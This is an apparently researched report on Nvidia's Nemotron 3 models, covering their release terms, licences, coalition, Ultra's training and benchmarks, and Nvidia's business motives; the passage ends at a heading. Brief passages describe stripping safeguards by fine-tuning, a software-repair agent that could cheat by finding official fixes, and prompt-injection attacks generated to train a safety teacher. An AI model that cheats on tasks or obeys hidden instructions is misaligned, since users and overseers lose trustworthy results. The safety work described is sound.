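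Nvidia also shared results from EnterpriseOps-Gym, in which agents complete office workflows using 512 tools. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Nemotron 3 Super Tops The Open-Source AI Model Chart* reported that Super came first among open models with an average of 27.3 points, so even the leading open model was far from reliable at this kind of work.

### Where Super stands in late 2026

Other open-weight models overtook Super within weeks. By the end of April, two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, had scored 54 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In early June, Super's score was still 36, while Google's Gemma 4 31B, with about a quarter as many parameters, scored 39.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026).

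Super's score of 36 is not comparable with scores from late 2026, because Artificial Analysis has replaced the index several times with harder versions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which was current in late November. That version has nine tests, including business projects that span several simulated weeks and a quiz in which models lose credit for inventing answers. Meta's Muse Ember also scored 36, in November, but on a much harder version than the one used for Super in March.

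Scores are much lower on the newer index. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the larger model in Super's family, scored 47.7 in June but 12 on the newer index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B*. Super scored well below Ultra in June, so it would probably score below 12 now.

Artificial Analysis lists no current index score for Super, which is common for older models. When Raschka updated his gallery of model designs on 2 November, only 15 of the 87 models he could match had a total score on version 5.0 of the index. By December, Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B* listed the model as deprecated and recommended Nvidia's newer Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Three providers still offered Super, at a median price of $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.90 per million output tokens. For an open-weight model of its size, the input price was typical and the output price was slightly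 above the median of $0.81.

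## What Nvidia published, and under which licence

Nvidia published far more of Nemotron 3 Super than most developers publish of their models, but not enough for anyone to train the same model again. The weights have a permissive licence, while the licence for most of the pretraining text forbids users from passing the text on and lets Nvidia end their access with 30 days' notice.

### What the release contains

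The table draws on Nvidia's technical report, model card and launch announcement.

| Part | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The base model; the finished model in 16, 8 and 4 bits; the reward model for human preferences | Copies from partway through training, such as the model before reinforcement learning |
| Pretraining text | About 11 trillion tokens | Text that Nvidia licensed from other companies |
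| Post-training examples | 40 million, by Nvidia's count | Several private sets |
| Reinforcement learning | Environments and about 10 of the 37 datasets | About 27 datasets |
| Recipes | Code for each stage, from pretraining to evaluation | Versions that run on all of Nvidia's data |
| Benchmark tests | Settings and software for most tests | Nvidia's own program for the BrowseComp web-search test |

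The weights contain 123.6 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a guide to the Nemotron family. That is 3 billion more than the count in the technical report. The prediction head that drafts tokens probably accounts for the difference, since the experts in a single LatentMoE layer contain 2.8 billion parameters.

Most companies will want the finished model, which they can fine-tune on their own support tickets or code. The base model is for developers who want to do the post-training themselves, for example to give the model a different style of reasoning.

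### Checking the token and sample counts

At launch, Nvidia put the pretraining data at 10 trillion unique tokens. The collections named in the model card come to slightly more.

| Collection | Tokens (trillions) | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC v2 and v2.1 | 9.13 | English web text, some of it translated or rewritten by models |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Code v1 and v2 | 1.09 | References to code on GitHub; synthetic code |
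| Nemotron-CC-Code v1 | 0.43 | Code from web pages |
| Nemotron-Pretraining-Specialized v1 | 0.34 | Synthetic science and programming exercises |
| Nemotron-CC-Math v1 | 0.13 | Mathematics from web pages |
| Total | 11.12 | |

Nvidia also released 9.3 billion tokens of synthetic exercises that it made for Super. The 10 trillion figure is therefore accurate if "unique" means only that Nvidia removed duplicate documents. The same facts can still appear several times, reworded by a model.

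The model card gives a total of 15.6 trillion tokens for all 153 training datasets, so the collections in the table make up about 71%. Some of the rest comes from other organisations' public datasets, such as Wikipedia, so outsiders can get it elsewhere. Nvidia went through its data 1.6 times on average to reach 25 trillion tokens, while someone with only the collections in the table would need about 2.2 passes.

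The 40 million post-training samples are harder to confirm because the model card's breakdown by language adds up to only 14 million. The two figures may count different things, but Nvidia does not explain the difference. Nvidia says the 40 million include fine-tuning examples, preference data and records of reinforcement learning, and that it used about 7 million directly for fine-tuning.

The data Nvidia withheld is more important than its size suggests. Nvidia lists 14 private datasets, five from other companies and nine of its own. Two of its own are for software repair, the skill that improved most during reinforcement learning, so outsiders would lack some of the data behind that gain.

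### Whether an outsider could rebuild Super

Nvidia's launch announcement says the recipes let developers reproduce Super's training. But Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* says the recipes use only the open part of the data, so results will differ from those in the technical report. It suggests applying the methods to one's own data.

The computing is expensive but not out of reach. The earlier estimate of $1.6 million for one pretraining run assumes Nvidia's newer chips and four-bit arithmetic. Older H100 chips cannot multiply four-bit numbers directly, so a group using them would need higher precision. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would take

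1.9 × 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 1.3 million chip-hours

That is 55 days on 1,000 chips, or about $4 million at $3 per chip-hour.

Reinforcement learning would add to this. Super made about 1.2 million attempts at tasks. If every attempt had reached the 64,000-token limit, the total would have been 77 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the pretraining total. Its share of the cost would be much higher, because chips are less efficient when generating text one token at a time, and software tasks also need containers and tests.

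A real project would also have to pay for failed runs and experienced engineers. A well-funded company or national laboratory could probably build a similar model, but most university groups could not.

### Between Olmo and weights-only models

The best-known fully open models are the Olmo family from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Artificial Analysis's Openness Index scores these and other models from 0 to 100, based on how freely people can use a model and how much its developer discloses about the data and methods.

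| Model | Openness score |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 89 |
| Apertus 70B, a Swiss model | 89 |
| Nemotron Nano 2 (9 billion parameters) | 67 |
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model | 6 |

The top and bottom scores come from Artificial Analysis' current ranking, and the Nemotron score comes from the index's launch in December 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Nemotron's high score to its detailed technical reports, open software and published datasets. Super's release follows the same pattern, so it is probably closer in openness to Nano 2 than to Olmo.

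Models released only as weights can have better licences than Nemotron and still disclose much less. In a draft of its scoring rules, Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0* gives GPT-OSS-120B the highest mark for its weights licence, above Nemotron Nano 2, but zero for disclosure of its pretraining data.

Super also doesn't fit neatly on the G7's scale. Its published data and code go beyond what the scale requires for "open weights", but that category also requires an open-source licence, and the Open Source Initiative has not approved Super's current one. Nvidia nevertheless calls Nemotron models "truly open source" on its product page, a description it rejects as inaccurate in its own guide.

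### The licence at launch and its replacement

Nvidia released Super under the NVIDIA Open Model License, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Nvidia later replaced that licence with the Nemotron Open Model License. Both allow commercial use without royalties, let users distribute modified versions and give Nvidia no claim to the model's outputs. They differ mainly in how a user can lose these rights.

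| Subject | Licence at launch | Current licence |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Rights end if a user weakens a safeguard without a suitable replacement | No such condition |
| Lawsuits | Rights end if a user sues anyone, claiming that the model infringes a copyright or patent | The same, and also for claims about the model's outputs |
| Changes to the terms | Nvidia may change them to comply with laws and regulations; users must accept or stop | Irrevocable, apart from the lawsuit clause |
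| Ethics rules | Users must follow Nvidia's separate Trustworthy AI terms | No such condition |
| Claims by third parties | Users must cover claims against Nvidia that arise from their use | The same |

The first licence required any replacement safeguard to be "substantially similar" and appropriate for the user's purpose (NVIDIA, 2025). A hospital that fine-tuned Super to discuss drug overdoses frankly with doctors would have had a good reason to remove some refusals, but its right to use the model would have depended on whether its own controls were similar enough. The licence included no criteria for judging that.

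The lawsuit clause covers lawsuits against any entity, although VentureBeat described it as applying to lawsuits against Nvidia. If a newspaper used Super to organise its archive and then sued a start-up because Super had reproduced its articles in the start-up's product, the newspaper could lose its right to use Super. NVIDIA (2025) kept this clause in the second licence and extended it to outputs, so the replacement is not more permissive in every respect.

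Users still welcomed the change. The Reddit user __JockY__, in *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*, called the old conditions "rug-pull clauses", meaning that Nvidia could withdraw the model after people had built on it. An irrevocable licence protects a company much better against that.

Super's weights come with a link to the licence on Nvidia's website instead of a copy of the text, so Nvidia could change the page and the model's files would not show it. A careful company would save a dated copy. Nvidia's catalogue also offers Super in a ready-to-run software package but names the older licence, so a company using that package should check which terms apply.

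Nvidia changed licences again for later models. In May, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source projects, released OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence that can cover a model's weights, code, documentation and data together. Nvidia adopted it for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August, but not for Super. OpenMDW-1.1 is simpler for companies that use models from several developers, because their lawyers need to review it only once. But the Open Source Initiative has not approved it either.

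### The stricter terms for the training text

Outsiders have to request access to most of the pretraining collections and accept a separate data agreement. The agreement (NVIDIA, 2025) allows a company to use the text only to train its own AI models internally. The company may not share the text or do anything that would place it under an open-source licence. It must also make sure its use of any copyrighted material is legal, because Nvidia does not grant rights to that material.

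Either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, after which the company has 14 days to delete the text. The company can keep the models it has already trained, but it can no longer use the text to train a corrected version. Even while the agreement is in force, it can't give other researchers a copy of the text to check its work.

The agreement also forbids publishing the results of tests on the datasets without Nvidia's written consent, though results about models trained on the data are exempt. Read literally, this means a researcher would need permission to publish a measurement of how much pirated text a dataset contained, which undermines one of the main reasons for releasing training data.

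NVIDIA (2025) warns that models trained on one of its pretraining datasets may also be subject to the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because models from those families generated some of the text.

The post-training data is much easier to reuse. Most of the datasets have a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone share and adapt them, including commercially, if they credit Nvidia. Nvidia's recipes are under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

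### The risks of weights that Nvidia cannot recall

As with any open-weight model, Nvidia could not recall Super if it turned out to be unusually helpful to attackers. That permanence also helps ordinary users. Nvidia scheduled its own online service for Super to end on 2 October 2026, but other companies still offered the model in December.

Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies with harmful requests. With Super, they can instead start from the base model, which has not had the safety training.

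A licence is a weak defence against this, because criminals can ignore it. The old safeguards clause mainly affected companies that obey their contracts, and it could have discouraged researchers from removing safeguards to study what happens. Nvidia's model card still advises users not to remove safeguards without a similar replacement, but the current licence does not require them to follow that advice.

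Nvidia also publishes Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a small model that screens text and images for harmful content. A bank could use it to stop customers from misusing its agent. It offers no protection when the person running the main model wants to cause harm, since that person can leave the safety model out.

One argument for accepting these risks is that openness lets outsiders find problems. For example, Super's model card lists SWE-Bench Verified among the public training datasets, and Nvidia also reports Super's score on that benchmark. The list does not show how Nvidia used the dataset. Nvidia may have used it to remove overlapping problems from other datasets, but if it trained Super on the test problems themselves, the score would be inflated. Outsiders can raise this question because Nvidia published the list, but they cannot fully settle it while some of the software-repair data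 remains private.

Open releases also allow experiments that a closed model would not. Allen-Zhu's study of recall, for example, relied on Nvidia's public web data. Prime Intellect and Unsloth, two companies that make tools for training models, are adding Nvidia's reinforcement-learning environments to their software, according to Nvidia's guide. Such work benefits from the data and environments as well as the weights, which is a reason to publish all three.

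The strongest reason to think that Super itself added little risk is that better open-weight models were already available. Qwen3.5-122B beat it on most of Nvidia's own tests, so someone looking for a capable model to misuse had little reason to wait for Super. But general benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and Nvidia's technical report and model card contain no safety scores. The argument also would not apply to a future Nemotron model that was more capable than every other open-weight model.

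## The Nemotron Coalition and later models, March to December 2026

On 16 March 2026, five days after releasing Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition to develop later models with other AI companies. The coalition started with eight members and a plan to build a shared base model for the Nemotron 4 family. Nvidia has since released Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest Nemotron 3 model, and several Nemotron 3.5 models. It expects to release the first Nemotron 4 model in early 2027.

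### The coalition's members and plans

Nvidia and the French company Mistral were to develop the base model together, and the other members would help mainly with post-training and testing. At the launch, Nvidia described what it expected each member to contribute (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Founding member | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Joint development of the base model |
| Black Forest Labs | Expertise in models for images and video |
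| Cursor | Performance requirements and test data from real programming work |
| LangChain | Software that connects models to tools, and tests of agents' behaviour |
| Perplexity | Experience in developing advanced models |
| Reflection AI | Work on dependable open systems |
| Sarvam | Expertise in speech and local languages |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Collaboration on data |

Some of these contributions are much more specific than others. Cursor promised datasets, while the entry for Reflection AI is general enough to apply to almost any developer of open models. The announcement says only that members "may" contribute, and they all continue to develop their own products.

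Nvidia's main contribution is computing capacity. It plans to train the base model on DGX Cloud and then publish it, so a company like Sarvam could adapt it to Indian languages without paying for pretraining. Nvidia did not say how much capacity it would provide. But it lists DGX Cloud among the purposes of its cloud agreements, so some of the $26 billion probably pays for this training.

Four more companies joined in June: H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. NVIDIA said they would contribute data, training environments, evaluation methods and specialist knowledge, but did not say which company would contribute what. IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, also lists Databricks and three cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike, ReversingLabs and Veracode, among the partners developing Nemotron 4. ReversingLabs and Veracode had just joined in December.

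Nvidia credits the coalition with contributions to Nemotron 3 Ultra, but these probably came late in the model's development. The model card dates that development from December 2025 to April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), and the coalition existed for only about the last six weeks of that period.

The clearest results so far are members' uses of Nvidia's models. NAVER Cloud received early access to Ultra and is using Ultra's architecture and the Nemotron datasets to train the next version of its own language model, HyperClova-X. Perplexity uses Ultra for search, and LangChain's agent software supports it. Apart from the early access, these companies could have done all this without joining, because Nvidia publishes the models for everyone.

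### Nemotron 3 Ultra's design

Nvidia released Ultra on 4 June 2026 for the hardest steps in an agent's work, such as planning a large program or reconciling hundreds of sources. Smaller models can do the routine steps. Ultra is larger than Super but has the same hybrid design, including LatentMoE.

| | Super | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 120.6 billion | 550 billion |
| Active parameters | 12.7 billion | 55 billion |
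| Layers | 88 | 108 |
| Numbers representing each token | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Numbers after compression for the experts | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Experts per LatentMoE layer | 512, of which 22 are active | 512, of which 22 are active |
| Pretraining tokens | 25 trillion | 20 trillion |

The experts hold about 94% of the model's parameters. Each expert has 2 × 2,048 × 5,120 = 21 million weights, so the 512 experts in each of 48 layers have about 515 billion in total.

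*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia's technical report, states that with 32-bit Mamba-2 states and an 8-bit attention cache, the states take up more memory than the cache until a text reaches about 64,000 tokens. Given the size of each layer, this implies four Mamba-2 layers per attention layer, or 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers. The attention cache then takes up only about 6 GB at a million tokens.

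### Two breakdowns in pretraining

The rule of thumb used for Super puts Ultra's pretraining at 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, 3.5 times as many as Super's. That would cost about $5.5 million at the same assumed speed and price. These figures exclude the work Nvidia had to discard the two times training diverged.

Training became unstable at about 8 trillion tokens because Nvidia, to save time, had begun adding up the output layer's gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. The multi-token prediction layers also use that output layer, but their errors have little weight in training, so their gradients are small. In the 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to 1 still gives 1. This rounding erased most of the prediction layers' contribution. Nvidia returned to an earlier checkpoint and went back to 32 bits, which made training stable again.

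The loss rose again at about 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found the cause. Switching the whole model to 16-bit numbers did not help, so four-bit arithmetic was probably not the cause. By then, the busiest expert in the first LatentMoE layer was receiving about 12 times as many tokens as the average expert, and the activations passing between early layers had started to spike. Nvidia treats both as signs of instability rather than causes.

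Nvidia resumed training from the point at about 15 trillion tokens and began reducing the size of the weight adjustments early, which prevented the divergence. It also shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens. As a result, Ultra trained on less text than Super, although it has 4.6 times as many parameters.

### How MOPD works

Nvidia had post-trained Super by mixing many kinds of task in each batch of reinforcement learning. As it added more environments for Ultra, each kind of task made up less of a batch and had less influence on training. Nvidia therefore added multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which specialised versions of the model teach a general one:

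1. Nvidia gives the general model, the student, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on all the environments.
2. It trains more than ten teachers, each for one area, such as software repair, web search or office work.
3. It briefly fine-tunes the student on examples from the teachers' training data.
4. The student attempts tasks from every area, and the teacher for each area scores every token the student writes.
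5. Nvidia trains new teachers from the improved student and repeats the process once.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. In the distillation that Nvidia used for Minitron, the student instead learned to predict existing text. The score for a token is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | s_t) − log π_student(y_t | s_t)

Here y_t is the token the student wrote, s_t is the prompt and everything before that token, and each π is the probability that a model gives to the token.

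Suppose the student is repairing a program and starts writing a command to run the tests. If the student gave the next token a 20% probability and the teacher gives it 60%, the score is log(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. Suppose the student then submits an untested repair. If the student gave that action's first token a 40% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.08, and training makes the token less likely.

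The score, averaged over the tokens the student might write, is negative unless the two models' probabilities are identical, so raising it moves the student towards the teacher. MOPD scores each token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives a long attempt one reward at the end. One attempt per prompt was enough, compared with 16 in the earlier reinforcement learning.

Nvidia also tried training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, as in Minitron, but this did worse on some agent tests. The teacher's probabilities may be unreliable in situations that the student reaches but the teacher rarely would.

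Two of the teachers involved problems specific to agents. The software-repair teacher could have cheated by finding the official fix in a project's later history, so Nvidia deleted that history and blocked attempts to download it. Nvidia trained the safety teacher to ignore instructions hidden in documents such as medical notes and support tickets. To create difficult attacks, Nvidia had Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each hidden instruction until Nemotron 3 Nano followed it. Nvidia's main results table for Ultra doesn't include a score for resisting these attacks.

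### What MOPD improved

| Test | Before MOPD | After MOPD | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal use (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Office work (GDPVal) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| Customer service for a telecoms company | 82.7 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 90% |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
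| Contest programming (LiveCodeBench) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Experts' hardest questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student model improved most on agent tasks. It outperformed its teacher at using a terminal, perhaps because it had also learned from the office-work teacher.

MOPD was much less effective on difficult questions. The reasoning teacher had trained on a large set of solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and the student had not trained on those solutions. The teacher can only score what the student writes, so it cannot pass on a line of reasoning that the student never produces.

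The brief fine-tuning in step 3 accounts for a large part of the gains. Without it, MOPD raised the office-work score to 35.3 instead of 46.7, and the web-research score to 33.0 instead of 44.4. Nvidia says the fine-tuning helps by bringing the student's attempts closer to situations the teachers know. The student may also have learned some of the skills directly from the examples, but Nvidia gives no scores for the student between the fine-tuning and MOPD.

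### Accuracy against named rivals

Nvidia says Ultra is about as accurate as leading open models. The company tested all the models itself under the same conditions, so this comparison is better controlled than the one it published for Super.

| Test | Ultra | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56.4 | 59.3 | 67.2 | 49.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 70.7 | 76.2 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
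| GDPVal | 46.7 | 54.7 | 50.4 | 34.6 |
| BrowseComp | 44.4 | 59.4 | 61.3 | 40.5 |
| PinchBench | 90.0 | 81.2 | 90.2 | 86.6 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 81.7 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 78.2 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 87.0 | 86.1 | 91.0 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 65.4 | 66.9 | 70.2 | 68.3 |
| Factual questions: correct answers | 24.1 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 35.9 |
| Factual questions: avoiding invented answers | 78.7 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 7.4 |

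"On a par" fairly describes Ultra's results against two of these rivals. In the full table, Ultra scores higher than GLM-5.1 on 14 of 29 tests and higher than Qwen3.5-397B on 15 of 31, counting customer service once. But it beats Kimi K2.6 on only 5 of 29, with one tie. In June, Artificial Analysis put Ultra about six points below Kimi K2.6 on its index. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, places Ultra's performance outside the top tier.

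Ultra is weaker than all three at repairing software, although Nvidia built it for agents. Nvidia reports slightly different scores for Ultra on the software-repair test in different places, but the highest, 71.9, is below Qwen's 73.6. The score also depends on the agent program used, ranging from 65% to 70.4% across five programs in Nvidia's developer post.

Ultra's best result is in avoiding invented answers. One of its teacher models had been trained to decline when uncertain, and Ultra's score rose from 46.3 to 78.7 during MOPD. But it answers fewer questions correctly than its rivals, so a company would still want to connect it to a reliable source of facts.

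Nvidia kept two tests aside until Ultra was finished, to check that the model had not simply improved on familiar benchmarks. Ultra came within 1.3 points of the best model on PinchBench and tied with Kimi K2.6 on ProfBench, a set of research tasks for professionals. These results are useful evidence that Ultra's skills carry over to new tasks, though the PinchBench result is the weaker of the two if Nvidia used the original version, which had serious grading faults.

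Ultra can also do much better at mathematics when given more computing power. Nvidia had it write 128 proofs for each problem, then check and refine them over several rounds. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 116 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, an American university competition.

### Testing the fivefold speed claim

Nvidia's claim that Ultra has five times the throughput of comparable open models depends on the rival and the workload. When Nvidia previewed the base model, it claimed Ultra was up to five times faster than the older GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. Nvidia compared the finished model with newer rivals. With inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 64,000, Ultra had 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1 and 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6, but only 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5-397B.

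All the models ran in four bits on GB200 chips, so Ultra did not have the advantage of lower precision that Super had in its comparison with Qwen. But part of the difference may come from the software, because Ultra ran on Nvidia's own inference program and the others on vLLM, an open-source one.

Ultra was slower than Qwen3.5-397B with inputs of 50,000 tokens and outputs of 2,000. Processing input is mostly arithmetic, and Ultra needs about 3.2 times as much per token because it has 55 billion active parameters, compared with Qwen's 17 billion.

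When a chip generates text for many users at once, their tokens together use almost every expert, so the chip has to read nearly all the weights at each step. Ultra has only 1.4 times as many weights as Qwen, and its small caches more than make up for the difference.

An agent that reads long files and writes short commands has a workload closer to the one on which Ultra lost. Prefix caching can help, but it is harder with Mamba-2 layers because they overwrite their state at every token. Nvidia's software therefore saves a copy of the state at regular intervals and restarts from the latest suitable copy.

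Tests outside Nvidia support a substantial speed advantage for individual answers. Artificial Analysis measured an average of about 183 tokens per second across several providers, around three times the speed of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. *Nvidia Announces Nemotron 3 Ultra* (ypyl, 2026) reports more than 300 tokens per second from one provider, DeepInfra, compared with 50 to 100 for similarly large models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The providers' hardware also affects these figures.

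Nvidia says Ultra can cut the cost of agent tasks by up to 30% because it used fewer tokens on two benchmarks, but its developer post does not name the models in that comparison. Users can save more by choosing medium reasoning effort, which uses about 2.5 times fewer tokens and lowers accuracy by about 7%.

As with Super, the speeds are for the four-bit version and the main scores for the 16-bit one. Compression lowered Ultra's Terminal-Bench score from 56.4 to 53.9 and its BrowseComp score from 44.4 to 41.4, while most other scores changed by less than two points. Few users could run the 16-bit version, because its weights take up 1.1 terabytes. The four-bit version needs at least four B200 chips or eight H100s.

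### The Nemotron 3.5 models

Nvidia's later models are smaller than Ultra, and several take more than text as input. The table separates models that Nvidia has released from those it has only announced.

| Model | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Released** | | |
| Nemotron 3.5 ASR | June 2026 | Transcribing speech as a person talks, in more than 40 languages |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | Inexpensive text processing |
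| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | Agent work that involves images and documents |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | October 2026 | Mid-sized model for text and images; small model for text |
| **Announced** | | |
| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | Mid-December 2026 | Quick choices within a group of agents |
| Nemotron 4 Super | Early 2027 | Long-running agents |
| Nemotron 4 Ultra and Lightning | After Nemotron 4 Super | Complex planning; routine work |

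Lightning has about 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, which is almost the same as Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA published it in four-bit form under the same licence as Ultra. Lightning also kept the hybrid design, judging by the model type listed with the files.

Super VL adds vision, which agents need when information is in a chart or a scanned form. NVIDIA (2026) presents it as a model for company workflows where one request may involve reading a document, checking several sources and following company policy. For example, a bank's agent could read figures from a scanned credit memo without a separate program to turn the page into text.

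The larger Bolt model has 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, and accepts images and text, according to Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*. At four bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 37 gigabytes, compared with 60 for Super, leaving much more room for users' caches on a single 80-gigabyte H100. A smaller text model, which covers 34 languages according to Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-E4B-GGUF*, better suits a company that needs many languages on modest hardware.

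Other companies are building on these and earlier models. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists SAP, Shopify and Salesforce among the companies using Nemotron models and data to create custom models and agents. In June, Visionbay.ai was adapting Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a variant of Nvidia's small model, for agents in factories.

Nemotron 3.5 Decision will have 8 billion parameters and is meant to sort customer requests, pick the right tool or decide whether a problem needs a larger model or a person. If most requests are simple, a company could save money by using Ultra only for the rest. But the savings depend on how often the small model correctly identifies difficult requests, because a mistake may cost more to correct than it saved.

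### The Nemotron 4 preview

Nvidia previewed Nemotron 4 at a conference in Washington on 1 December 2026. Nvidia says that the family has a new architecture and that Nemotron 4 Super will generate tokens five times faster with "frontier accuracy" on agent tasks. *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the architecture should keep agents fast as the text they process grows and let each chip serve more users. The hybrid design in Nemotron 3 had the same aims.

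IT之家 reports the claimed speed increase as up to five times on programming, mathematics and multilingual tests. Nvidia does not name the baseline model in its summary. Faisal takes the comparison to be with earlier Nemotron models, but Nvidia's promise of the highest efficiency "in its class" suggests a comparison with other companies' models of similar size.

The baseline matters a great deal, since Ultra's results ranged from a 5.9-times advantage to a disadvantage, depending on the rival and the length of the texts. Once Nvidia releases the weights, outsiders can compare Nemotron 4 Super with its rivals at the same precision, on both long answers and long inputs.

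## Competing with customers who buy Nvidia's chips

Several of Nvidia's largest customers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, charge businesses for AI models, while Nvidia gives its own away. Nvidia has also invested in some of these companies and guaranteed a large part of OpenAI's data centre costs. The rivalry looks mild so far. Nvidia's models compete mainly for routine business work, and its accounts show no sign of lost chip sales, although the chip shortage could be hiding them.

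### Nvidia's stated reasons

In March 2026, Bryan Catanzaro told WIRED that it was in Nvidia's interest to help the AI ecosystem develop, Malik reported. He had explained why in a January interview with Interconnects, saying that Nemotron serves two purposes.

The first reason is to help Nvidia decide what chips to build. Designers make an AI chip fast by optimising it for particular kinds of calculation, so they need to know which ones future models will use. For example, the number of bits per value and the design of a mixture of experts both affect what the chips and the network between them must do. Nvidia can't learn all this by asking customers. Catanzaro said that Meta helps as much as it can, but that such findings are expensive to obtain and companies guard them closely. Kari Briski, another Nvidia vice president, has also said that training models lets the company test its systems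 and plan new hardware.

The second job is to support developers outside Nvidia, because every new use of AI is a chance to sell more chips. Catanzaro compared this with the early days of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. In 2006, when he was a graduate student at Berkeley, Nvidia's chief scientist visited and encouraged people to try CUDA. Catanzaro rewrote part of a machine-learning program in about 15 minutes, and it ran roughly 200 times as fast as his ordinary code.

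Catanzaro called Nemotron a business decision rather than charity, which makes his account more believable. But the first job explains only why Nvidia trains models. Nvidia could learn the same lessons about hardware without publishing the weights, so the second job must be the reason it publishes them.

### Why a chip seller wants cheap models

Two products are complements if people use them together, like cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. The software developer Joel Spolsky applied this idea to the software industry on his blog, Joel on Software (2002). He observed that most companies spending heavily on open-source software did so because it was good business.

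AI models and chips are complements too. Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens for a closed model, with $2 covering computing and $8 going to the model's developer. The company uses 1,000 million tokens a month, so it spends $10,000, including $2,000 on computing.

The company then switches to an open model that needs the same computing per token. The provider running the model charges $3 per million tokens, $2 for computing and $1 for its service. At that price, the company finds more uses for AI and triples its consumption. Its bill falls to $9,000, but $6,000 of that now pays for computing. The chip seller and the customer both gain, while the closed model's developer loses $8,000 a month.

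The result depends on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Case | Million tokens a month | Computing cost per million | Share run on Nvidia chips | Spending on Nvidia-based computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 1,000 | $2.00 | 100% | $2,000 |
| Open model, usage triples | 3,000 | $2.00 | 100% | $6,000 |
| Open model, usage stays the same | 1,000 | $2.00 | 100% | $2,000 |
| More efficient open model, usage triples | 3,000 | $0.50 | 100% | $1,500 |
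| Open model, usage triples, most work moves to rival chips | 3,000 | $2.00 | 30% | $1,800 |

Nvidia designs Nemotron to need less computing per token, which could reduce demand for its chips. In its results for the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said four companies that run models for others had cut costs by up to a factor of ten with open models on its Blackwell chips. If a tenfold saving came entirely from using less chip time, usage would have to grow tenfold to keep demand for chips the same. Huang argued in August that usage was growing fast enough. According to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), he said an agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human user.

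The table also leaves out how the closed developer spends its $8,000. If the developer had been spending half of that on Nvidia chips to train its next model, total spending on Nvidia-based computing would have been $6,000 before the switch, so switching would gain Nvidia nothing. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that about 70% of venture capital invested in AI goes to computing (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*).

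A chip seller also benefits from having many customers. The essay *Laws of Tech* describes how companies try to dominate one layer of an industry while encouraging enough competition in a neighbouring layer that nobody can dominate it. If one lab controlled the market for models, it could bargain hard over chip prices. Peddie reports that Huang welcomed the opposite trend in August, saying that a single lab had driven the expansion of data centres a year earlier, but that there were now several leading labs, many start-ups and a thriving open-model ecosystem.

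### Investments in AI labs

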